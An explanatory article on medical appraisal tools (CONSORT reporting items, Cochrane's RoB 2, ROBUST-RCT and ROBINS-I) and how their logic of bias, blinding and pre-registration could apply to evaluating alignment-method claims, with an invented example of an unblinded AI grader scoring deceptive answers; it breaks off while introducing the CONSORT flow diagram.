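# Risk-of-bias tools and CONSORT reporting as templates for appraising alignment papers

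## How does a reporting checklist differ from a risk-of-bias tool?

Critical appraisal means judging from a published paper how far to believe its result. Medicine uses two kinds of tool for this. A reporting guideline lists what a paper must disclose. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996 and has had 30 items since its 2025 update. A risk-of-bias tool is a structured set of questions that a reader uses to judge how far flaws in a study may have distorted one of its results. The usual one for trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health care evidence.

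Researchers who train AI models claim that an alignment method works, much as medical researchers claim that a drug works. An alignment method is a procedure, usually a form of training, meant to make a model behave as its developers or users intend. Whether the two medical instruments could help someone reading alignment papers depends on what the instruments do. Both were originally designed for randomised trials.

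### The randomised trial

A randomised trial compares two or more groups of patients, called arms, that receive different treatments and are assigned by chance. On average, this makes the arms alike at the start in everything that affects recovery, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them points to the treatment. It only works if nobody can foresee the next assignment, because staff who know the sequence can turn a patient away or delay enrolment until the assignment they want comes up (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*). Trials therefore use allocation concealment, which hides the next assignment from those enrolling patients until the patient is in the trial, for example by having a central office issue assignments by telephone or computer. Blinding begins after that point and keeps specified people,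 such as the patients, their doctors or the data analysts, unaware of who is in which arm. The outcome is whatever the trial measures, such as deaths, blood pressure or a pain score, and the outcome assessor is whoever measures it.

People often confuse allocation concealment with blinding, although a trial can have either without the other. Concealment is always possible, but blinding sometimes isn't, such as when a trial compares surgery with no surgery, or the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb.

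Blinding the outcome assessor has a counterpart in AI research. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001) reports on a Canadian trial that compared two drug regimens for multiple sclerosis, one of them combined with plasma exchange, against a placebo and a sham procedure. Two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received. Neither regimen beat the placebo in the blinded neurologists' assessments, but the unblinded neurologists' assessments of the same patients showed an apparent benefit. Partly for reasons like this, *Blinding in randomised trials* (2002) advises readers to put more trust in trials that at least blind the outcome assessors, unless the outcome is one, such as death, that leaves little room for opinion.

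### Bias and imprecision

The unblinded neurologists' error was bias, which *RoB 2* (Sterne and colleagues, 2019) defines as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without flaws would show. Imprecision is random error, which arises because a study includes some patients and not others. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, distinguish the two by imagining many repetitions of the same study. If the study is only imprecise, the answers vary but are right on average, whereas if it is biased, they are wrong on average.

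A 95% confidence interval measures imprecision. If an unbiased study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a trial in premature babies. With early treatment, 429 of 1,344 babies (31.9%) died or still needed oxygen at their due date, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) with delayed, selective treatment. The difference is 6.3 percentage points in favour of early treatment, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 9.9. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference.

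Enrolling more patients narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce bias. If the multiple sclerosis trial had been ten times as large, the unblinded assessments would probably have given a much narrower interval around a benefit that the blinded neurologists did not find. Higgins and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis, which statistically pools several trials, can also produce a narrow interval around the wrong estimate when the studies are invalid.

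There is no comparable formula for bias. A flaw such as poor allocation concealment can inflate the effect in one study, shrink it in another, and leave it unchanged in a third. Appraisers usually can't tell how much a flaw changed a given result, so they speak of the *risk* of bias.

### Disclosure and judgement

CONSORT grew out of a complaint about how papers reported trials. In *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, an editorial welcoming the first version, Altman (1996) objected that authors could hide their procedures behind the single word "randomised". Altman wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done, they should be told explicitly". Hopewell and colleagues still open their guide to the 2025 version with that line.

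Authors fill in the checklist themselves. Altman describes the routine the *BMJ* was adopting, in which authors would submit a copy of the checklist with their manuscript, giving the page on which they had dealt with each item. A completed checklist is therefore a kind of index and contains no verdict on the trial. Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument" and that it does not lay down correct methods for every trial. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines across health research, likewise describes them in *What is a reporting guideline?* as tools for researchers to use while writing.

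Readers fill in a risk-of-bias tool, typically while preparing a systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the trials on a question. They judge one result at a time, because a trial's death counts may be reliable while its pain scores are not. Blinding illustrates how this differs from a reporting checklist. CONSORT requires authors to state whom they blinded. A reader using RoB 2 must decide whether the outcome assessors knew the treatments and, if they did, whether that knowledge is likely to have influenced the scores. A paper that reports blinding nobody therefore satisfies the checklist item, but the reader still has to assess the risk of bias.

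A paper can disclose everything and still describe a badly biased trial. Altman's example was alternate allocation, in which the first patient gets one treatment, the second gets the other, and so on, so anyone enrolling patients can work out what comes next. Authors who used this method would meet the CONSORT requirement by reporting it, but that would not make their result more trustworthy. Trials with non-random methods like this generally give biased results, according to Hopewell and colleagues. In the 2017 handbook chapter, Higgins and colleagues group compliance with CONSORT with ethical approval and sample size calculations, as marks of quality that are unlikely to bear directly on the risk of bias.

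The opposite case, a sound trial with a thin report, is harder to spot. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared the original protocols of 56 cancer trials by one American research group, the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, with the 58 resulting papers. All 56 trials had concealed allocation properly by randomising patients centrally, but only 24 of the papers (41%) mentioned the concealment. The gap was wider for sample size calculations, which the investigators had done in advance for 44 trials but only nine papers reported. The papers did, however, report patients who dropped out about as fully as the group's own files did.

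Soares and colleagues point out that their trials were a select sample, from a group whose protocols had to pass several rounds of internal review and then review by the National Cancer Institute, so the results don't show that thin reports usually conceal good trials. They also cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials that reached the opposite conclusion, that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods. When a paper doesn't mention a safeguard, then, a reader can't tell from the omission alone whether the trial lacked it. Asking the trialists directly helps less than one might hope, because they tend to give overly favourable answers about their methods.

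Older instruments mixed how well a trial was reported with how well it was conducted. A 1995 survey, described by Higgins and colleagues, found 25 scales and nine checklists for assessing trials, with between three and 57 items each. Many of the scales awarded points for reporting something, regardless of how well it had been done. A trial with perfect concealment would lose points on such a scale if its methods section was terse, and a trial with a poor procedure could gain points if the paper described it frankly. *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* lists "Do not use quality scales" as the first of the principles behind the original risk-of-bias tool, which Cochrane's working group designed in 2005.

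Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, found researchers using the percentage of checklist items that a paper meets as a measure of its quality, with no agreement on whether 70% or 80% should count as good. In their view, complete reporting should come first and supply the facts for a formal assessment of bias. A risk-of-bias tool is not much use on a paper that leaves out the methods, and someone still has to judge a paper that describes them completely.

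### An efficacy claim in alignment

An efficacy claim is a claim that an alignment method works, based on a comparison between models with and without it. The simplest design compares a baseline model, which has not had the training in question, with a treated model, which has. These two models correspond to the arms of a trial. Researchers give both the same test prompts, and a grader scores every answer, for instance as deceptive or honest. The grader corresponds to a trial's outcome assessor and may be a person, but is often another language model. The claim rests on the difference between the two models' scores.

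The parallel with a clinical trial is inexact in places. Developers can copy a model exactly, which is impossible with a patient, so both arms can start from the same model and random assignment matters less. But the grader's position is very close to that of the neurologists in the multiple sclerosis trial.

In an invented example, a team reports that its training method makes a model less deceptive. The team gives 400 prompts each to a baseline model and the treated model. A language model grades the answers and marks 80 of the baseline model's (20%) and 48 of the treated model's (12%) as deceptive. The team's instructions to the grader identify which model wrote each answer.

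The difference is 8 percentage points. Its confidence interval depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.026

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.026 ≈ 0.03 to 0.13

The method therefore appears to cut deceptive answers by between 3 and 13 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance in the selection of prompts is a poor explanation for the gap. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because both models answered the same prompts, a paired analysis would usually give a somewhat narrower interval, but it requires knowing which prompts the models differed on.

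The interval reflects imprecision, or at least the part that comes from the choice of prompts. If the team trained only one model with its method, a second training run might give a different result, and the interval doesn't account for that. It also doesn't measure bias, because the calculation doesn't include what the grader knew. With 40,000 prompts and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to roughly 7.5 to 8.5 points, but a grader inclined to favour the treated model would still do so across all 40,000, and that bias alone could in principle produce the whole gap.

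Suppose the team's paper says that the grader knew which model it was scoring. The reporting on that point is then complete, but a reader assessing the risk of bias would still have to ask whether the knowledge could have changed the scores. It plausibly could, because calling an answer deceptive takes far more judgement than recording a death. If the team had left this detail out, the reader would have only two percentages and an interval, and would have to infer what the team probably did.

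## How does the Cochrane tool turn answers into a judgement of bias?

RoB 2 splits the judgement of a trial result into small, mostly factual questions. Fixed rules turn the answers into a proposed rating. The assessors, usually systematic reviewers, can overrule it if they give a reason.

### Choosing the result and the effect

The assessor first writes down the two treatments, the outcome and the exact result being assessed, such as a risk ratio of 1.52 (the risk in one arm divided by the risk in the other). The assessor also lists on the form the documents they consulted, which may include the trial's protocol, its public registry entry and letters from the investigators, as well as the published paper.

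Each result needs its own assessment, so a single outcome may need two if the investigators analysed it in two ways. Users often wrongly rate whole studies instead. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 267 reviews published outside Cochrane, 81.7% of which made this mistake.

The assessor must also decide which effect the number should measure, because patients don't always get the treatment they were assigned. The effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference between the arms as the trial formed them, whatever the patients then did. The effect of adhering, or per-protocol effect, is what the treatment does when people follow the plan. A health service deciding whether to offer a screening programme needs the effect of assignment, since some of the people it invites won't come. Someone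 deciding whether to attend would rather know the effect of adhering.

The two can differ considerably. The full guidance to the tool, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), describes START, a trial that compared immediate with deferred drug treatment for HIV. In the deferred arm, 30% of the patients started treatment earlier than the protocol specified, so comparing the arms as assigned probably understates the difference between starting at once and actually waiting.

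Dropping the patients who departed from the plan doesn't solve this, because those who keep to a treatment may be healthier or more careful than those who give it up, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Better methods exist, but they rest on strong assumptions, and few published trials use them. For these reasons, *RoB 2*, the 2019 paper that introduced the tool, says most reviews are likely to estimate the effect of assignment.

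### The questions

Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019) list the signalling questions in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2) SHORT VERSION (CRIBSHEET)*. The version for the effect of assignment to an intervention has 22 questions in five domains, and each domain covers one way bias can enter a result. The version for the effect of adhering to an intervention has six questions in the second domain instead of seven.

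| Domain | Questions | What the assessor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 3 | Was the sequence random? Did the trial conceal it until staff had enrolled and assigned each patient? Do differences between the arms at the start suggest that something went wrong? |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 7 | Did patients or carers know the assignments? Did the trial itself cause departures from the planned treatment, and did these affect the outcome? Did the analysts keep patients in their assigned arms? |
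| Missing outcome data | 4 | Does nearly every patient have a recorded outcome? If not, could the outcome itself explain why some are missing? |
| Measurement of the outcome | 5 | Was the method suitable and the same in both arms? Did the outcome assessor know the treatment, and did that matter? |
| Selection of the reported result | 3 | Did the analysts follow a plan that they had fixed before seeing results by arm? Did they pick this number from several measurements or analyses? |

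The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". A "yes" can suggest a lower or higher risk of bias, depending on how the question is worded. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating, and the difference only records whether the assessor had firm evidence or made a judgement.

"No information" is only for cases where the paper lacks the detail and a guess would be unreasonable. If a paper says only that the trial was "randomised", the assessor would normally choose "no information" for the question about the sequence. But if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with a strict word limit, the assessor should answer "probably yes", because such a unit very likely generated the sequence properly.

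Missing information doesn't always count against a trial. If the randomisation methods are adequate, a paper with no data comparing the arms at baseline can still get the best rating in the first domain, because the assessor is asked whether there are signs of a problem and has found none. But a paper that gives no indication of how many patients have missing outcomes will usually get the worst rating in the third domain, since any trial report should include that.

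Several of the domains are narrower than their names suggest. The second covers only departures from the intended treatment that the trial itself caused. For example, patients may learn about a new drug while giving consent, feel unlucky to be assigned to the comparison arm, and seek the drug elsewhere. Patients who stop a treatment as they might in ordinary care don't count. The judgement in the third domain depends on why data are missing. Data lost because a measuring device broke don't bias the result, but in schizophrenia trials continuing symptoms make patients more likely to drop out, so the missing patients are probably doing worse than those who stay.

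To illustrate the fifth domain, Higgins and colleagues imagine investigators who measure depression on two scales and analyse each in two ways, as final scores and as changes from the start. They publish the most favourable of the four results. They also measure anxiety but publish nothing about it. Choosing the result this way biases the depression finding, and RoB 2 is designed to detect that. The unpublished anxiety result could mislead a review of anxiety treatments, but it doesn't distort the depression finding, so reviewers have to deal with it separately.

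### A worked case: pain and deaths

Each domain gets one of three ratings: "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk of bias". These ratings refer to the risk of *material* bias, meaning bias large enough to affect the conclusions someone could draw from the result.

An invented trial shows how the rules for outcome measurement work. An intensive care unit randomly assigns patients on ventilators to a new painkiller or to usual care, without a placebo. The patients can't speak, so the nurse who gives the drug scores their pain from their faces and movements. The nurse uses an established scale at the same hours in both groups, and also records deaths.

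| Signalling question | Pain score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Was the method of measurement inappropriate? | No | No |
| 4.2 Could measurement have differed between the arms? | Probably no | No |
| 4.3 Did the outcome assessor know the treatment? | Yes | Yes |
| 4.4 Could that knowledge have influenced the assessment? | Yes | No |
| 4.5 Is it likely that it did? | Probably yes | Not applicable |
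| **Proposed rating** | **High risk** | **Low risk** |

A "yes" or "probably yes" to either of the first two questions leads to "high risk", whatever the other answers. Question 4.1 covers cases like a portable glucose meter that is unreliable at very low readings, in a trial that counts episodes of severe low blood sugar. Question 4.2 covers subtler problems. For example, if a new drug causes headaches, doctors may order more brain scans for patients taking it and find more symptomless tumours, even though the drug causes none.

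The nurse's trial passes both questions. If the nurse had been blinded, the assessor would have stopped at 4.3 and rated the result "low risk". Because the nurse knew the treatments, the assessor has to ask whether that knowledge could have changed what the nurse wrote down. It could hardly have changed the number of deaths, so the result for deaths is still at low risk. Reading pain from a face takes judgement, so for pain the assessor goes on to 4.5.

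That last question separates "some concerns" from "high risk", and it calls for the most judgement. The nurse treats these patients and may want the drug to work, and people tend to expect more from a new drug than from usual care. Both are reasons to answer "probably yes". If an independent nurse had done the scoring and the drug had been compared with a rival painkiller, "probably no" would be reasonable, and the rating would be "some concerns". Higgins and colleagues consider influence likely, for example, when patients report their own symptoms in homeopathy trials or when a physiotherapist assesses recovery after delivering the therapy.

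If patients reported their own pain, they would be the outcome assessors. Blinding the nurse or whoever else read out the questionnaire would not be enough, because the patients would still know which treatment they had received.

If a paper doesn't say whether the nurse knew the treatments, the rules treat "no information" at 4.3 like a "yes", and the assessor moves on to 4.4. For deaths, the omission makes no difference, because the answer to 4.4 is "no" either way. For pain, the judgement then depends on 4.5, where the rules again treat "no information" like a "yes" and propose "high risk". Failing to report blinding therefore matters most when measuring the outcome involves opinion. At 4.2, by contrast, "no information" rules out "low risk" even if the blinding was perfect.

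This domain mainly concerns errors that differ between the arms. A blood pressure gauge that reads 10 units too high for everyone doesn't change the difference between the arms, because the error cancels out. A gauge that reads 20% too high slightly exaggerates the difference. True averages of 100 and 110 become 120 and 132, so a difference of 10 looks like 12. But it can't create a difference where there was none. RoB 2 covers errors that affect both arms in the same way only in question 4.1.

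### The overall rating

The overall rating for a result is generally its worst rating in any domain. A result is at low risk only if it is rated low risk in all five domains, and a single "high risk" rating makes it high risk overall. The pain result in the invented trial is therefore at high risk however well the unit randomised its patients, but the result for deaths, which the same nurse recorded, could still be at low risk.

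The rule is flexible only when a result has "some concerns" in several domains. The assessor may then raise the result to "high risk" if those concerns together substantially lower confidence in it. The guidance doesn't say how many domains that takes.

Assessors can also record which way they think a bias pushes the result, but Higgins and colleagues tell them not to guess the direction without a clear rationale.

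### Why Cochrane doesn't add up scores

Adding up points for each safeguard can hide a serious bias. On an invented ten-point scale, with one point for each safeguard, the pain result might lose only one point for the unblinded nurse and score nine. But the nurse's expectations could in principle account for the entire difference in pain, and the nine other safeguards do nothing to prevent that.

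Giving blinding more points would help only if someone knew how many more to give, and there is no general answer. *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* argues that the weights in scales are hard to justify, and that scores relate inconsistently and unpredictably to the size of reported effects. In one test, researchers used 25 scales to pick out the high-quality trials from the same 17 trials comparing two types of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In the trials rated high-quality, the estimated reduction in clot risk with the newer type ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the scale.

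Cochrane had doubts about scoring before it had any risk-of-bias tools. In its first formal guidance, from 1994, it warned that complex scoring systems took longer and had not proved more reliable (quoted in Pacheco and Riera, 2025, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*).

Using the worst domain rating as the overall rating has drawbacks too. It assumes that "high risk" is equally serious in every domain, so assessors have to apply the label evenly. It also gives the same overall rating to a result with one serious flaw and a result with four. Reviewers can partly make up for this by publishing the domain ratings alongside the overall one, as *RoB 2* recommends.

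### What changed from the 2008 tool

Cochrane published the first version of the tool in 2008 and revised it in 2011. Assessors described what the trial had done about each source of bias and then judged the risk without an algorithm. From 2011 they rated the risk as "low", "high" or "unclear".

"Unclear" could mean two things, and a reader couldn't tell which from the rating alone. Usually the paper gave too little detail. In one Cochrane review, the assessors rated allocation concealment in an HIV trial "unclear" because the paper said only that a data centre had created the randomisation list. But the 2011 instructions also called for "unclear" when the paper said exactly what had happened but nobody knew whether it mattered, for instance if patients who knew their treatment had taken extra drugs of unknown effectiveness.

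"Unclear" ratings were also very common, and few trials were rated low risk. RoB 2 replaced "unclear" with "some concerns", which means a middle level of risk rather than an unknown one. It also includes "probably" answers, which encourage assessors to draw reasonable inferences when a report gives little detail.

RoB 2 also narrowed what assessors could object to. The old tool had a domain for "other bias", whereas RoB 2 has five fixed domains and doesn't let users add any. Its designers left out funding source, even though studies have linked it to trial results, because they reasoned that a sponsor can only distort a result through one of the five domains. They also wanted to end confusion over whether a trial without blinding was automatically at high risk. Under RoB 2, such a trial can be at low risk in the second domain if knowledge of the treatments didn't lead to departures from the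 plan.

The designers expected this to lead to more results being rated low risk, so a rise in low-risk ratings after 2019 would not in itself show that trials had improved.

### The complaint that RoB 2 is too complex

In a survey of 187 review authors who had used the 2008 tool, 44% said it took them longer than 20 minutes and 7% longer than an hour, although 83% found the time acceptable. RoB 2 then added questions, rules and some unfamiliar terms. Pacheco and Riera recall a workshop at a Cochrane conference in Edinburgh where participants spent two hours on the first domain and still couldn't agree on how to approach it.

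D'Souza and colleagues give a more detailed account of using RoB 2 to assess 49 results in a review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. All were experienced reviewers, but only one had used the tool before. They found that the crib sheet often lacked the detail they needed and that the training videos contained advice missing from the written guidance. They eventually wrote their own document to record how they had interpreted the questions.

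That document shows how much the ratings depend on decisions that the algorithm doesn't make. Few of the trial reports said whether patients or staff had departed from the planned treatment because they were in a trial. The team assumed that they had not unless something suggested otherwise, which allowed a rating of "low risk" in the second domain. Answering "no information" would have led to "some concerns". The team also seems to have made a mistake in their paper. They wrote that the second domain could not be at low risk if the people delivering a therapy knew the assignments, but RoB 2 allows a low-risk rating in that case, and the team's own next entry relies on this.

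Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, argue that RoB 2 sacrificed simplicity for rigour, and that this most affects junior reviewers, who often do the assessments. They also cite evidence that assessors using RoB 2 often disagree in their ratings. Their alternative has six core items. Two cover whether the allocation sequence was random and whether it was concealed. Three cover blinding, with one item each for patients, the staff who treat them and outcome assessors. The last covers how many patients' outcomes the analysis left out.

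For each item, the assessor records what happened and then judges how much risk of bias it created. For the nurse's pain scores, the answer to whether the trial blinded the outcome assessor would be "definitely no", and the risk would be "probably high" or "definitely high". The blinding and randomisation items have no "unclear" or "no information" option, so assessors have to infer an answer. A team can let its junior members record what happened and leave the judgement of risk to someone more experienced.

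Wang and colleagues say that earlier tools often combined these two steps. That is less true of RoB 2's measurement domain, where question 4.3 covers what the assessor knew and the next two cover whether that knowledge mattered. The bigger difference is that ROBUST-RCT makes eight items optional, including selective reporting. A team that used only the core items could therefore miss that the investigators published only the best of their four depression results.

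The developers chose items partly by how easily non-experts could judge them. They tested the instrument with 15 junior reviewers, and four of the first five got an item on intention-to-treat analysis wrong. The panel dropped the item and covered part of the problem under missing data. After that, the junior reviewers consistently answered the core items correctly. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because each reviewer assessed only one trial and answers counted as correct if they matched the assessment of two of the developers.

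ROBUST-RCT also covers only trials that randomise individual patients to parallel arms. Pacheco and Riera expect researchers to adopt it faster than RoB 2, but they note that it closely resembles the 2008 tool and ask whether the problems that led Cochrane to replace that tool will return.

### Studies without randomisation

RoB 2 and ROBUST-RCT are meant for randomised trials. *ROBINS-I* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2016) introduced a separate tool for studies that compare groups formed in other ways, for example by doctors choosing who gets a drug. The tool compares each study with a target trial, an imaginary, unbiased randomised trial that would answer the same question in the same kind of participants. Bias is the systematic difference between the study's result and the result expected from the target trial.

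The target trial doesn't have to be feasible or ethical. To assess a study of smoking, the reviewer can imagine a trial that assigns some people to start smoking. Describing that trial forces the reviewer to specify the participants, what the two groups receive and which outcome matters. This makes it easier to see how the real study falls short of the target trial.

ROBINS-I has seven domains. The last four, on deviations, missing data, measurement and selection of the reported result, largely match those of RoB 2, because randomisation gives no protection against what happens after treatment begins. The first three cover problems that proper randomisation would have prevented:

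- **Confounding:** something that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. If doctors give a new drug mainly to fitter patients, those patients may do better whether or not the drug works.
- **Selection of participants:** whether someone enters the study, or when the study starts to follow them, is related to both the treatment and the outcome.
- **Classification of interventions:** the researchers put some people in the wrong treatment group.

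The ratings are "low", "moderate", "serious" and "critical" risk, with a separate category for too little information. A study at "low" risk is comparable to a well-performed randomised trial, and Sterne and colleagues expect studies to reach that level for confounding only in exceptional cases. A study at "moderate" risk is sound for a study without randomisation. A study at "critical" risk is too flawed to provide useful evidence, and reviewers should leave it out of any pooled analysis.

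Many comparisons between AI models resemble these studies more than they resemble trials. Suppose a company trains its newest model with an alignment method, and the model gives fewer deceptive answers than the previous one. The new model may also be larger and have learned from different data, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. The target trial would train copies of a single model in the same way except for the alignment method.

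Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* describes a 2025 update that should make the tool easier to use and its ratings more reliable. The ROBINS-I development group added a short set of questions that identifies studies at critical risk of bias early, as well as algorithms like those in RoB 2. For some questions, the group also split yes and no into "strong" and "weak" answers that lead to different ratings, a distinction RoB 2 does not make.

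## What does CONSORT require a trial report to say?

To answer RoB 2's questions about a trial, an assessor needs facts that often only the investigators have, such as who could see the allocation list and why patients dropped out. CONSORT lists the facts that authors should publish.

### From 1994 to 2025

Two proposals for better trial reports appeared in 1994, the Standardized Reporting of Trials (SORT) statement and the Asilomar initiative. They led David Moher and Drummond Rennie to organise the first CONSORT statement in 1996, according to the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*. *The revised CONSORT statement* mentions one early critic of the 1996 version, Meinert, who objected that the terms were unclear and the flow diagram incomplete. A revision followed in 2001, with a long companion paper explaining each item, and a second revision followed in 2010. *Reporting randomised trials of social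 and psychological interventions* notes that the 2010 checklist had 25 items. The April 2025 version has 30.

Since 2020 the CONSORT and SPIRIT groups have worked as a single group. SPIRIT is a similar checklist for trial protocols that dates from 2013. The two checklists now share much of their wording, which makes it easier to compare a trial's plan with its report.

### How the 2025 version came about

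The CONSORT group began revising its list with a scoping review, a broad survey of the literature, to collect published comments on the 2010 version (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). The group also built a database of research on trial methods and bias, which held 846 publications by April 2024, according to Østengaard, Barrientos and Boutron.

The group then used a Delphi survey to get feedback on a list of possible changes. In this kind of survey, a panel rates the same proposals over several rounds, and participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before they rate again. This lets people reconsider without arguing face to face with a more senior colleague. The CONSORT survey had 317 respondents in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with including each item, and could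 comment or suggest new items.

Thirty invited experts discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. When they disagreed, the organisers took anonymous polls, but these were advisory and had no fixed threshold for agreement. The experts did not reach consensus on a proposal to have authors state the trial's "estimand", a precise definition of the effect they want to estimate, including how they treat events such as a patient stopping the drug. A smaller executive group wrote the final wording and checked it with the experts.

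This process shows what trial specialists agree on, which is weaker than showing that every item helps readers detect bias. The panel also leaned towards methodologists, with 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists among the respondents and 17 patient representatives. The explanatory paper partly makes up for this by giving reasons for each item, usually with a published example and any available evidence. That evidence is uneven. Researchers have compared the effects reported by trials with and without allocation concealment, but the case for reporting how patients helped to design the trial (item 8) rests more on whether the findings are relevant to patients.

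### What the items let a reader check

CONSORT lists its items in the order of a journal article. The table below groups them by what a reader can use them for.

| What the reader can check | Items |
|---|---|
| Did the investigators follow a plan made in advance? | 2, 3, 10, 14, 16, 21d, 23b, 28 |
| Who had an interest in the result? | 5 |
| Could anyone have influenced who entered which arm? | 17, 18, 19, 25 |
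| Who knew the treatments? | 20 |
| What did each arm actually receive? | 13, 24 |
| Did the analysis include everyone? | 21b, 21c, 22, 26 |
| Did the treatment cause harm? | 15, 27 |
| Which patients and settings does the result apply to? | 8, 11, 12, 23a |
| Could someone else repeat the analysis? | 4, 21a |
| What was the trial for, and what do the authors conclude? | 1, 6, 7, 9, 29, 30 |

The largest group of items concerns the trial's plan. Item 2 covers registration, which means describing the trial in a public database before it begins. Authors name the registry and give the trial's number and registration date, because an entry made after the results is weak evidence of what the investigators originally intended. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors decided to consider only trials registered before the first patient enrolled, though some trials still go unregistered.

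Registry entries are often vague about the analysis, so item 3 requires authors to say where readers can find the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Hopewell and colleagues advise the trial's steering committee to approve the protocol before anyone is assigned to a treatment, and the analysis plan before the dataset is locked for analysis.

Item 14 shows how much detail a plan needs. For an outcome such as depression, authors must name the scale, the number they take from each patient (such as the final score or the change from the start), the way they combine those numbers across patients (such as the average, or the share whose score at least halved) and the time point. In the RoB 2 guidance's depression example, the investigators had four results to choose from. If they had also left open which of two ways to combine patients' numbers and which of four visits to use, they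 would have had 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. A reader who saw only one of these results, and no plan, couldn't tell whether the investigators had picked it before or after seeing the other 31.

Item 10 requires authors to report and explain important changes to their plans, which sometimes have good reasons. In one trial, a monitoring board that was still blinded to the treatments noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to detect a difference in deaths. The steering committee added a second main outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart problems. Since the board had not seen results by arm, it could not have been prompting a change to get a favourable answer. The same change would be far more worrying if someone had made it after comparing the arms.

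Authors have often not reported such changes. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome (one that the investigators named as most important). A second comparison, of 48 Canadian trials, found differences in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes.

Item 21d requires authors to distinguish the additional analyses they planned from those they thought of later. Many of these analyses concern subgroups, such as older and younger patients. If investigators try enough subgroups, the treatment will probably appear to work in one of them by chance. A result that is statistically significant for women but not for men also does not show that a drug works better in women, since the two effects may hardly differ. Investigators need to test the difference itself. In a survey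 of 72 surgical trials, 27 reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. The investigators had devised 91% of these after the fact and tested for a difference between subgroups in only 6%.

CONSORT covers funding, which RoB 2 leaves out. Item 5a includes the funder's role in the design, analysis and writing, which may matter more than the funding itself. In a review that Hopewell and colleagues cite, industry-funded trials exaggerated effects by an average of 5% (interval −6% to 15%), so chance could explain the difference. The average was 12% (interval 3% to 19%) for trials with a high risk that the funder influenced the work. Of 200 trials published in 2015, 89% had a funding statement but only half described the funder's role. Item 5b, new in 2025, covers the authors' conflicts of interest.

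### Allocation, blinding and delivery

Items 17 to 19 divide randomisation into three steps: making the random list, hiding it, and using it to assign patients. Even a good list can be predictable if investigators randomise in blocks, as many do to keep the arms equal in size. If each block of four has two places for each treatment, a nurse who has seen the first three patients in a block get two new drugs and one placebo knows the fourth will get the placebo. Authors therefore have to report block sizes under item 17b. Varying the sizes at random makes prediction harder.

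Item 18 covers how the investigators hid the list. "We used sealed envelopes" is not enough detail, because someone can hold a thin envelope up to a lamp or open several and choose one. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce a good example from a report that describes foil-lined envelopes. Staff wrote the patient's name on the outside, and carbon paper copied it onto the card inside. They also filmed each envelope so that a second researcher could later check that it was still sealed when the name was written.

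Item 19 requires the report to say whether the people who enrolled and assigned patients had access to the random allocation list. A doctor who made the list and also enrols patients could know the next assignment even if it is sealed in a foil-lined envelope. In a sample of reports from 199 medical journals, 63% gave too little information to tell whether the same person had made the list and assigned the patients.

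Item 20a requires authors to report who was blinded, meaning who did not know which treatment each patient received. The explanatory paper lists patients, the staff who treat them, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts. Authors should not rely on labels such as "double-blind" without defining them, according to the paper. Item 20b covers how the blinding worked, for example whether the placebo matched the drug in colour and taste. The way drugs are coded can also matter. If every bottle of the new drug carries the code A, revealing one patient's treatment in an emergency reveals it for the whole arm. Using a separate code for each patient limits how many others are unblinded.

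CONSORT doesn't require investigators to test the blinding by asking patients at the end of the trial which treatment they think they had. A patient who has recovered may guess "the new drug" because they recovered, so a correct guess doesn't show that the blinding failed.

Item 24a, also new in 2025, covers the treatment that patients actually received. In one trial, both arms took aspirin and a second anti-clotting drug. One arm was supposed to stop aspirin after three months and the other to continue it for at least a year. At six months, 14.4% of the first arm were still taking it, so, as in the START trial, the arms differed less than planned. Reports often omit this kind of information. In a review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, only 14% described how the surgeons had actually carried out the treatment.

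### Following patients through the flow diagram

The flow diagram shows how many patients reached each stage of a trial and why others did not. *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a blank version that starts with everyone the investigators assessed for the trial and splits into two columns after randomisation.

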